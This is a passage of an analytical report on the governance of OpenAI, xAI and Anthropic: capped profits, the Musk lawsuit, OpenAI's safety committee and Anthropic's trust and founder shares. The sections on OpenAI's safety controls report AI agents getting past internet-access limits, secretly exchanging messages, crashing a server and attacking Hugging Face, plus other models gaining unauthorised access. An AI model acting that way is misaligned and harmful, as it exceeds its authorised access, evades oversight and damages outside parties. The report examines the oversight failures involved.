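OpenAI also changed the official wording of its mission. In earlier tax filings, it described its aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its filing for 2024, submitted in November 2025, it stated the aim as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In February 2026, Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar at Tufts University, pointed out in The Conversation that "safely" had been dropped.

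The Charter had used almost the same short mission statement since 2018 and discusses safety at length elsewhere, so the deletion of "safely" is poor evidence that OpenAI cared less about safety in 2025 than it had a year earlier. The deletion could still matter in a dispute, because it would be easier to argue that an unsafe product breached a mission that included the word. The removal of the phrase about financial return may be more telling, because OpenAI Group now has shareholders with an unlimited claim on its growth and could hardly keep describing itself as unconstrained by the need for a financial return.

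### What the lost cap was worth

A hypothetical example shows what the nonprofit gave up. Suppose investors and staff hold capped claims totaling $300 billion, which the company pays in full before the nonprofit gets anything. If the company is worth $1 trillion, the nonprofit receives the remaining $700 billion. With a 26% stake and no cap on what investors and staff can receive, it would have $260 billion.

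If the company does less well, however, the nonprofit is better off with the 26% stake. At a value of $350 billion, the capped claims take $300 billion and leave the nonprofit $50 billion, while a 26% stake is worth $91 billion. The two arrangements are equal when V − 300 = 0.26V, where V is the company's value in billions of dollars, so V = 300/0.74, or about $405 billion.

| Value of the company | Nonprofit's share with capped claims of $300 billion | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the equity |
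|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $0 | $78 billion |
| $350 billion | $50 billion | $91 billion |
| $405 billion | $105 billion | $105 billion |
| $500 billion | $200 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $700 billion | $260 billion |

The cap was therefore most valuable in the future OpenAI's founders created it for, in which AGI makes a single company extraordinarily rich. The ordinary stake offers better protection if the company earns less than hoped.

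The result depends heavily on the total of the capped claims, which OpenAI has not published. If they came to $1 trillion, the break-even value would rise to about $1.35 trillion, and the 26% stake would be worth more at OpenAI's latest valuation. Caps that rose by 20% a year would also have increased the total.

The example also assumes that the company would be worth the same under either arrangement. OpenAI defends the recapitalisation by arguing that it wouldn't be, because investors would provide less money under a cap. Suppose the uncapped company reaches $1 trillion and the Foundation's stake is worth $260 billion. With $300 billion of capped claims, the nonprofit would do worse under the old structure only if the cap held the company's value below $560 billion, a reduction of more than 44%. That is possible, but OpenAI hasn't offered enough evidence for it.

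According to Transformer, Mowshowitz thinks a fair exchange would have given the nonprofit more than half the shares. In the invented example, the nonprofit would need 40% of the shares to match its old claim if the company were worth $500 billion and 70% if it were worth $1 trillion, so the fair share depends on how optimistic the valuation is. The Foundation also received a warrant, which OpenAI says gives it a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The warrant restores part of the nonprofit's claim if the company is extremely successful, but when the deal closed, OpenAI had not said how many shares it would provide.

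The recapitalisation also changed incentives. Under the old structure, any value above $300 billion would have gone to the nonprofit, so investors would have had no financial reason to press for it. With ordinary shares, investors and staff receive 74% of any such increase. But the old cap did not restrain investors while the company was worth less than $300 billion, because they received every extra dollar. Above the cap, the nonprofit would have had a financial reason to allow harmful sales, since it would have received all the money from the sales it was responsible for stopping, though it could spend that money only on its charitable purpose.

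### Musk v. Altman

Musk asked a federal court to undo the restructuring. He accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves unjustly and of breaching a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit he had helped fund into a source of private wealth. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* reports that he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the recapitalisation.

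Musk's donations to OpenAI came to about $38 million, according to International Business Times, while The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* puts them at about $44 million. OpenAI replied that he had sued only after starting a competitor. He had also tried to take control of OpenAI in 2018, which made him an awkward defender of its independence, though his claims could still be right.

The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). She accepted the verdict at once and dismissed the claims as untimely (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). She said there was "a substantial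 amount of evidence" for the jury's finding (WNYC, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*).

The time limits were three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk filed the federal case in August 2024, so he needed to show that the limitation period had begun no earlier than August 2021 for the charitable trust claim and August 2022 for the unjust enrichment claim. According to FindLaw, he testified that he realised what OpenAI had become only in 2022, when he heard that Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion and concluded that it must expect a large return. OpenAI argued that he should have known much earlier. It had announced its capped-profit company and Microsoft's first investment in 2019.

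The jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they stopped at the first question on the verdict form. Neither OpenAI's victory nor Musk's insistence that he lost only on timing is therefore evidence of whether the restructuring was proper. Even if the jurors had gone further, they would not have judged whether OpenAI's products were safe, because Gonzalez Rogers had made clear that she didn't want the trial to become a debate about AI's dangers.

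The outcome exposes a weakness in relying on donors to protect a founding purpose. OpenAI moved away from its original form in steps, each of which could look like a reasonable way to fund the mission. A donor who sued over the 100-times cap in 2019 would have struggled to show much harm, but one who waited until the consequences were obvious could find it was too late to sue. State officials have longer, since California gives its attorney general ten years to act against a charity's trustees, but the attorneys general had already negotiated and accepted the terms of the recapitalisation.

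Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Some reports that summer described an appeal by Musk's side already before that court, but in a separate case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

### When xAI stopped being a benefit corporation

Musk set up xAI the year before he first sued OpenAI. Press accounts still disagree about its legal form. O'Brien and Beaty described it as a public benefit corporation in May 2025, and Transformer did the same that October, but both descriptions were out of date.

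X.AI Corp. was formed as a for-profit corporation on 9 March 2023, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from Nevada's official business portal. The printout does not mention benefit status. Peterson's *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal* first reported that the company had organised itself as a Nevada benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. Its stated purpose was a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

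CNBC reported in August 2025, based on Nevada secretary of state records, that xAI had given up its benefit corporation status by 9 May 2024. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* dates the change to May 2024, but it could have happened earlier. The most reliable conclusion is that xAI was a benefit corporation for no more than 14 months and has not been one since 9 May 2024 at the latest. The news accounts that contradict this probably repeated xAI's original status without checking for a later filing, an easy mistake because xAI did not announce the change.

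xAI has given no public reason. It raised $6 billion that same month, and ordinary corporate status may have made the company simpler for investors to understand, but there is no evidence that they asked for the change. Ending the status also freed xAI from reporting duties. At the time, Musk was already suing OpenAI for abandoning its public purpose. He had first sued in a California court in February 2024, then withdrew that case and filed the federal one.

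The change removed the duty of xAI's directors to consider the company's effect on society, though there is little sign that they had wanted the legal protection this duty gave them. It took no control or profits from anyone, because Musk already controlled the company, no nonprofit or trust could overrule him, and shareholders were already entitled to all the profits.

The reporting duty might have been more useful. The Decoder reports that Nevada law required xAI to obtain an outside assessment of its public benefit and publish a report every year, a stricter rule than Delaware's. xAI merged with X in March 2025 and became part of SpaceX in early 2026. If xAI had still been a benefit corporation when Grok began editing photographs to undress women, it would have had to account publicly for its effect on society that year, and an outsider would have had a reason to ask about the images.

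## OpenAI's safety controls since October 2025

OpenAI's recapitalisation ended the nonprofit's claim to all profit above a cap, but it created safety duties that xAI's directors never had. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the deal only after OpenAI accepted 20 conditions (the "restructuring agreements"). Nine months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which was a serious test of the agreements.

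### What OpenAI agreed to

The Foundation's power comes from special shares called Class N stock. Under the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors as long as it holds this stock, and it can also remove them. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or, in most cases, create new shares that vote for directors. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N stock.

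Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation's ordinary shares, a 26% stake, also make such a vote hard to win without its support. If each share had one vote, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to agree.

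On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission. If delaying a launch for a month of extra tests would cost $1 billion in sales, an ordinary PBC board could weigh the lost sales against the danger, but OpenAI's board cannot consider the loss to shareholders.

Directors could still argue that the mission needs the revenue, since OpenAI has long claimed it needs capital to build safe AI. The agreement also doesn't define safety and security, beyond including any decision the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) makes in that role. A chatbot that makes lonely users dependent could therefore be treated as a safety issue or an ordinary product decision, depending on who classifies it.

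The SSC belongs to the Foundation, and its chair can't be a director of OpenAI Group. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own safety framework would allow the release. A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group gives it an "effective approval right" over actions that affect safety. California's officials were due to receive a copy of that contract, but the public has seen neither the contract nor the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers. The published terms give the SSC oversight of both the development and release of OpenAI's models, but are less clear about whether it can stop a training run or an internal test.

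OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet California's officials every quarter. It must also give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and models the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. OpenAI had a year to find a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board.

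### Who can enforce the conditions

Most of the conditions depend first on the Foundation using its powers, and then on a state official noticing if it doesn't.

| Condition | Who can act inside OpenAI | Who can go to court |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation appoints and removes directors | The Foundation's board | The attorneys general, if the Foundation's directors neglect their duty |
| Directors consider only the mission in safety decisions | The Foundation's board, by replacing directors | The attorneys general |
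| SSC can halt releases | The SSC | The Foundation, under its contract with OpenAI Group; the attorneys general, if the SSC neglects its duty |
| OpenAI Group provides staff and resources | The Foundation's board, which settles disagreements | The Foundation, under its contract; the attorneys general |
| OpenAI Group reports every year and meets officials | The Foundation's board, by pressing OpenAI Group | The attorneys general |

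The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who here are "all of humanity". Members of the public therefore depend on her or California's attorney general to act for them. Shareholders have little reason to enforce a rule that requires directors to disregard shareholders' financial interests.

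California can take disputes over its agreement with OpenAI to a court in San Francisco, and the company can't end the agreement without the state's consent. But the agreement sets no penalty for a breach, so a judge would have to decide the remedy.

The state also has mixed incentives. Its agreement with OpenAI includes safety conditions and a commitment to keep both headquarters in California. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that California attracted $366 billion of venture capital for the industry in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Forcing OpenAI to slow down may therefore reduce the state's revenue.

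### Two delays and a new director

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him describing "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On other occasions, the committee held up a model by asking for more data before its final review. Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

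His testimony is meaningful evidence because he was under oath and delaying a model can cost the company sales. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The delays may have happened before October 2025, since the SSC already existed under the old structure. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI Group respects the committee's authority, or that the committee asked only for delays that cost the company little.

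On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, as the second director to serve only on the Foundation's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreements' first year, suggests that the appointment was a public relations move during the uproar over Hugging Face. That might explain the timing, but Christiano would still be useful on the board because he understands the technology and owes no duty to OpenAI Group's shareholders.

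He and Kolter are still only two of the Foundation's 11 directors. To remove an OpenAI Group director, they would need the votes of four colleagues who sit on both boards.

### The pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI slowed its work several times in the second half of 2026. In August, it paused some training and testing as its new model, GPT-6 Astra, approached the level of hacking ability the company classes as critical. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

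A broader pause followed in September, after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI had stopped all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any operation that let them use tools. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that month, which it had planned to release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

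These decisions were probably expensive, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI always puts growth first. But there is no public evidence that the SSC caused the September pause or the decision to shelve the model. Managers may have acted on their own judgement, or because another incident would have been disastrous while several states were already investigating the company.

The committee may also have been involved in private, as it was in two earlier delays that became public because Kolter had to testify. Outsiders can credit OpenAI for stopping, but they can't yet count either decision as a success for the Foundation's control.

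### Who does the overseeing

Nine of the 11 Foundation directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. When they oversee the company for the Foundation, they are often judging decisions they made or accepted as company directors. The agreements require annual training on the two sets of duties, but Not For Private Gain expressed doubt in 2025 that even conscientious directors could always keep them separate.

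Some directors also own shares in or run companies that deal with OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* lists OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman and fellow director Adam D'Angelo own shares. OpenAI has also discussed buying electricity from Helion, a fusion company in which Altman's stake is worth about $1.7 billion. Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

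A director who owns part of a supplier stands to gain when OpenAI expands quickly, and a long pause in training could reduce that supplier's sales. The more obvious danger is that OpenAI pays too much for chips or power, and none of this shows that a director let an unsafe model through. The agreements require most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, but they let the board decide which outside interests would compromise a director's judgement.

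The Foundation also has a financial reason to favour speed. It holds a warrant that depends on a tenfold rise in the share price, and Not For Private Gain warned that this could bias the SSC's decisions about releases.

Staffing may be a bigger problem. The SSC's members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation also had no chief executive, although it had hired several people to run its grant programmes. Taylor, the nonprofit's chair, testified that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that OpenAI Group was the part that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the whole arrangement. Even so, the answer was strange, because the nonprofit's main power over the company concerns safety.

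If the SSC is short of staff, lack of money can't be the reason. The Foundation announced in March that it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year, and fifty overseers costing $1 million each would add only 5% to that. The Foundation can also demand free help from OpenAI Group, and its own board makes the final decision on how much help is reasonable. The Foundation's directors could fix a staff shortage without anyone else's permission. The committee may already borrow OpenAI Group's safety researchers, but those researchers would be checking the managers they work for.

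### Two sets of safety rules

The SSC can demand more than OpenAI's safety frameworks require, but its members are part-time directors who will probably rely on the frameworks for most decisions. OpenAI last updated the older of its two frameworks, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. In May 2026 it added a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the European Union's AI rules and SB 53, California's safety law for the most capable models.

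Not For Private Gain compared the two documents and found that the newer one was weaker in several ways.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a critical level of capability | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such commitment |
| Testing by outsiders | OpenAI works with third parties | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |
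| Judging risks and safeguards | An internal Safety Advisory Group is responsible | The group has no such assigned role |

California can penalise OpenAI under SB 53 for breaking the weaker rules, but the stricter rules in the Preparedness Framework, which is still in force, depend mainly on OpenAI and the SSC for enforcement. A company has an obvious reason to promise less in a document that can lead to penalties. The difference between the two sets of rules is most worrying for internal models, because the Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing.

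The Preparedness Framework was also out of date. It did not yet set out safeguards for models at the critical level, and OpenAI had said it would update the document before any model reached that level. In August it promised to revise the framework, but by early September it had classed Astra as critical for hacking and still had not published the update. OpenAI had added protections, including more isolated testing and closer monitoring, but without the update the SSC had no published standard for judging them.

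In February, before the second framework appeared, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI rejected the accusation.

### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they had been exchanging messages since 12 May. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity that month but did not understand its significance.

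On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking skills, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, and the attack began that weekend. According to Not For Private Gain, which drew on OpenAI's own reports and press accounts, the company took about a week to realise that its models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and reported it to the police. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

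OpenAI was testing how well these models could hack, so it had good reason to take unexplained activity seriously, although the warnings look clearer in hindsight than they did to staff who each saw only part of the problem. The company had also stressed the importance of monitoring models it used internally, but its automated monitors of the agents' reasoning were not running on these tests.

Resuming testing on 7 July was a safety decision, so any director involved should have considered only the mission, not the cost of delay. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether a director was involved, whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier escapes, or whether the committee had any say in how OpenAI tested unreleased models.

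Either the SSC knew about the warnings and showed poor judgement in letting the tests continue, or the company failed to inform the people responsible for oversight. The agreements could easily allow the second failure. They entitle Kolter to attend OpenAI Group's board meetings and receive the same safety information as its directors, so if staff never told the directors about a problem, he had no guaranteed way to learn about it.

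OpenAI said afterwards that the SSC would oversee its investigation. This is part of the committee's job, but the committee may itself have missed warnings, so it is not ideally placed to judge who did. The independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research also published an investigation of the incident, but it focused on the agents' behaviour.

OpenAI's structure can't fully explain the incident, because models from Anthropic and Meta, companies with different controls, also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during 2026. The incident is better evidence that the Foundation's legal powers did not produce adequate supervision than that those powers made matters worse.

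### California's lawsuit

State officials began demanding answers from OpenAI in August, when fifteen states sent it a joint letter. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes the letter as a demand for transparency and accountability. Alabama issued a subpoena later that month, and California announced a formal investigation in September.

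On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, this was the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that it couldn't contain its models. The state blames a culture that prioritised growth over safety.

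The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these were cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Many could have been minor, but the state says OpenAI refused to provide enough detail for anyone to tell.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem all the leading AI developers have recognised, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported. He said the company had worked extensively and transparently to address the problem and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that he pointed to stronger safeguards and the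 detailed reports OpenAI had published.

Pusateri's point about the rest of the industry is a good argument for rules that cover every developer, but it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI ignored warnings about its own tests. The two sides also disagree about how much the company has disclosed. Bonta's office complains that it received public blog posts and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has cooperated. If a judge in the lawsuit orders OpenAI to hand over its records, they could help settle that dispute and might also show what the SSC knew.

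Bonta has his own reasons to sue OpenAI. He had approved its recapitalisation, and the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) shows that critics were urging him to revisit the deal as early as May. But the company also brings his state a great deal of investment, which gave him a reason not to sue.

The state wants a judge to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It is also asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each loss of control counted as a violation, 80 of them would cost each defendant at most $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If a court instead found that OpenAI had misled a million customers and counted each customer as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

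Both of the state's claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, rest on laws that apply to businesses generally. California could have brought them against a developer with no nonprofit parent, so the case does not directly test the restructuring agreements. It could still make OpenAI's voluntary promises more enforceable. If a court decides that breaking a published safety policy misled the public, OpenAI would face some legal risk for breaking the stricter rules in the Preparedness Framework. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

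### The annual report and a share listing

OpenAI Group's first annual report on its mission would be a natural place to explain what the SSC did. Not For Private Gain found that the company had not published one by early September 2026, and it is unclear whether it has done so since. The agreement sets no exact date for the report, but by 28 October 2026 a year had passed since the recapitalisation.

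Not For Private Gain called for the report to explain what OpenAI counts as a safety decision, when the Safety and Security Committee has required safeguards or delays, and what staff and money the committee has. A report without those details might still satisfy the wording of the agreement, which requires only that the report "demonstrate" progress toward the mission.

OpenAI also has to explain how the Foundation's control would work after a stock-market listing. Altman called a listing "the most likely path" when the recapitalisation closed (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025), and OpenAI has since filed confidentially to sell shares.

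A stock market listing would not by itself end the Foundation's power to appoint directors. Bracy (2026) explains in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Class N stock is separate from the Foundation's ordinary shares, so the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still choose the board. The Foundation must also approve any change to OpenAI Group's charter that would specifically weaken the Class N stock, and it must give California at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a significant reduction in that stock's rights. The notice gives California time to object or go to court, but the agreement gives it no automatic veto.

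If the Foundation sold all its ordinary shares, it could also no longer help block a shareholder vote to remove a director. Assuming one vote per share, as before, investors with 67% of the shares could then remove a director, whereas now they would need about 90% of the shares the Foundation doesn't own. They still couldn't remove more than a third of the board in a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements. But directors who knew that investors could dismiss them might be more reluctant to support an expensive delay.

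The effect of a listing on the SSC is harder to predict because the committee's approval right depends on the unpublished contract. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the right would survive a listing. Bracy's coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of share sales, to make OpenAI fully disclose its governance risks before listing. Investors would want to know whether the committee can halt a profitable product, and the public would learn this from the disclosure too.

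## Anthropic's trust, its founders' votes and its safety promises

At OpenAI, a committee can halt a model release, but most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), by contrast, have no financial stake in the company and no part in managing it. They can choose most of the directors, who could halt a release, but they can't halt one themselves.

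Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 gave its founders power separate from the trust's. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve a special class of shares for Dario Amodei and his six co-founders. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's newsletter comparing the prospectus's seven drafts, points out that the first had no founder share. By the time Anthropic published the prospectus in October, the founders had a guaranteed majority of the general shareholder vote, with no expiry date.

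### Five classes of share

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out who holds each class and what it can vote on.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
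| T (one share) | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of directors, four of seven | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Only on certain limited matters" | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The general vote covers most shareholder matters, including the three board seats the trust doesn't fill. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of these votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) similarly describes investors as buying shares without getting a say.

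Anthropic's control body, like OpenAI's, did not stop the company from raising money. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that demand was nearly seven times the number of shares on offer. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the underwriters had taken up their full option on extra shares. That brought the offering to 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion, excluding a private sale to business partners.

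The founders hold a far larger share of the votes than of the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists their holdings at the end of September, which add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares, or roughly a tenth of the company. That total includes options and some shares that Amodei votes for other people. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Amodei's own stake at about 2%.

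Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders can sell or give away 98% of the stock they held at the listing before losing a say over the Class F share. If all seven did so, they would together own about 0.2% of the company and still control 50.1% of the general vote.

For now, the Class F share gives control to founders who have a great deal to gain from growth. At the offer price, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion. All seven have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares. Doing so might make them more cautious, because a founder who has given away nearly everything gains little from a reckless launch. The trustees have no stake for the same reason.

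### Replacing a director

If the trustees think a director they chose is too willing to approve risky launches, they can remove her and elect someone else without a vote by the founders or public shareholders. They can't do this for the other three seats. Public shareholders can't win those seats if the founders oppose them, because Class F shares carry more votes than all Class A shares combined.

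Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of the seven can decide an ordinary matter, and Amodei can't decide it alone. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that some decisions need a larger majority. If the founders can't reach the required majority, the Class F votes are generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if three founders backed a candidate, three opposed her and one abstained, while 60% of Class A votes supported her, the Class F votes would also split 60–40 and she would win. Public shareholders therefore have real influence over these seats only when the founders can't reach the required majority.

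NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees can't dismiss Amodei, the chief executive, but can elect directors who might. Even if they did, he could keep his seat on the board, because it is one of the three that the trust doesn't fill.

The trust can elect four directors, but one of its seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026 and was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The trust had filled its other seats with Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. The other three directors were Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and the investors' representative, Yasmin Razavi.

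The company's charter at the time let the chief executive break a three–three tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so for more than four months the trust's directors could not outvote the other three. The trustees had the power to fix this, and the delay may have had a good explanation, such as a long search for the right person. But those months included the summer's security incidents, when a majority independent of management would have been most useful.

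### Changing or removing the trust

When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that most changes to the trust would need the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. It also included the failsafe that Morley and colleagues describe, which lets a sufficiently large majority of stockholders make changes without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic did not publish how large that majority must be. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, objected that nobody could therefore tell whether the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

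The company's charter gives the trust better protection than that critique suggests. Delaware law normally requires that a company's board propose any change to its charter, and that the holders of a class of shares approve any change that harms their rights. The trust elects most of the board and holds the only Class T share, so it has a defence at each stage. loops found that Anthropic's charter before the listing had no clause that let shareholders override the trust. It allowed the Class T share to become an ordinary share only if the trust and large majorities of other share classes agreed.

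loops concluded that any power to dismantle the trust must come from the separate trust agreement, which was not public in early October. The trust also seemed to be a party to an unpublished voting agreement, which might limit its choice of directors. Anthropic was asking the public to have confidence in a control body while keeping the rules for abolishing it private.

The listing introduced another possible way to override the trust. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. That would explain why Anthropic created Class E, which goes only to employees and votes on a few matters. But this is a commentator's summary and does not establish what majority the founders would need.

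Depending on the size of that majority, the power could be easy or almost impossible to use. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees. Suppose each had one equal vote, and consider two hypothetical thresholds. A simple majority would require about 2,500 votes, while an 85% majority would require about 4,250. About 750 objectors could save the trust under the 85% rule, but not under the simple majority rule.

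If Mowshowitz is right, the listing made employees important in a way they weren't when the founders designed the trust. To defeat their board in 2023, OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign, whereas Anthropic's could help defeat the trust by voting. Class E shares don't entitle their holders to profits, but many of the employees who hold them also own ordinary shares, which would lose value if the trust blocked a valuable product. But employees who worry that the company's models are unsafe could use their votes to protect the trust from the founders.

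Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T share ends up with someone who does not share its mission. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose, according to a Reuters story published by KSL that cites the company's filing. This safeguard is modest because directors of a public benefit corporation have wide freedom to decide how much weight to give that purpose.

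### What happens when the founders leave

The Class F share lasts until fewer than three of the seven founders remain in Founder LLC, so five would have to leave. With five founders left, three can decide an ordinary vote. With three left, two can, and those two could outvote every public shareholder in a company worth more than $1 trillion.

Libnanews reports that once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins. When that period ends, about 18 months after the process started, Anthropic buys back the share for nothing. The arrangement can also end if Founder LLC dissolves.

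Class A shareholders would then elect the three directors the trust doesn't choose. The board would divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, so a hostile investor would have to win more than one annual election to replace all three of those directors. The trust would keep its majority as long as the Class T share remained in place. Once enough founders left, the trust would no longer face a united group with more than half the general vote. Mowshowitz writes that the trust will then run Anthropic, which is a little too strong because managers and directors would still run the company.

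### Stopping a model release

Managers and the board decide whether to release a model, normally without a shareholder vote. If managers planned to launch a model in ten days and the trustees thought it was unsafe, the trustees could advise the board to stop it. If the board refused, the trustees could remove up to four directors and elect others who would vote for a delay. But they would first have to find those people, and the new directors would need time to understand the evidence, so the model might launch before they could vote.

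The trust's power therefore works best as a threat. A director who expects the trustees to replace him for approving a dangerous model may vote against it before they have to act. This depends on the trustees learning about the danger early. According to loops, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares, but an ordinary product launch might not count as a transfer.

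The members of the board's safety and risk committee in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust chose both, so it has some influence over the directors closest to these decisions. But both run or have run large organisations outside AI, and they rely on Anthropic's staff to explain the technical risks.

In 2023, Anthropic said it expected the trustees to deal mainly with long-range issues and not to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. One of its examples was making sure that leaders had an incentive to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first to market. This division of work is sensible for most decisions, but it leaves a gap if managers mistake a dangerous launch for a routine one.

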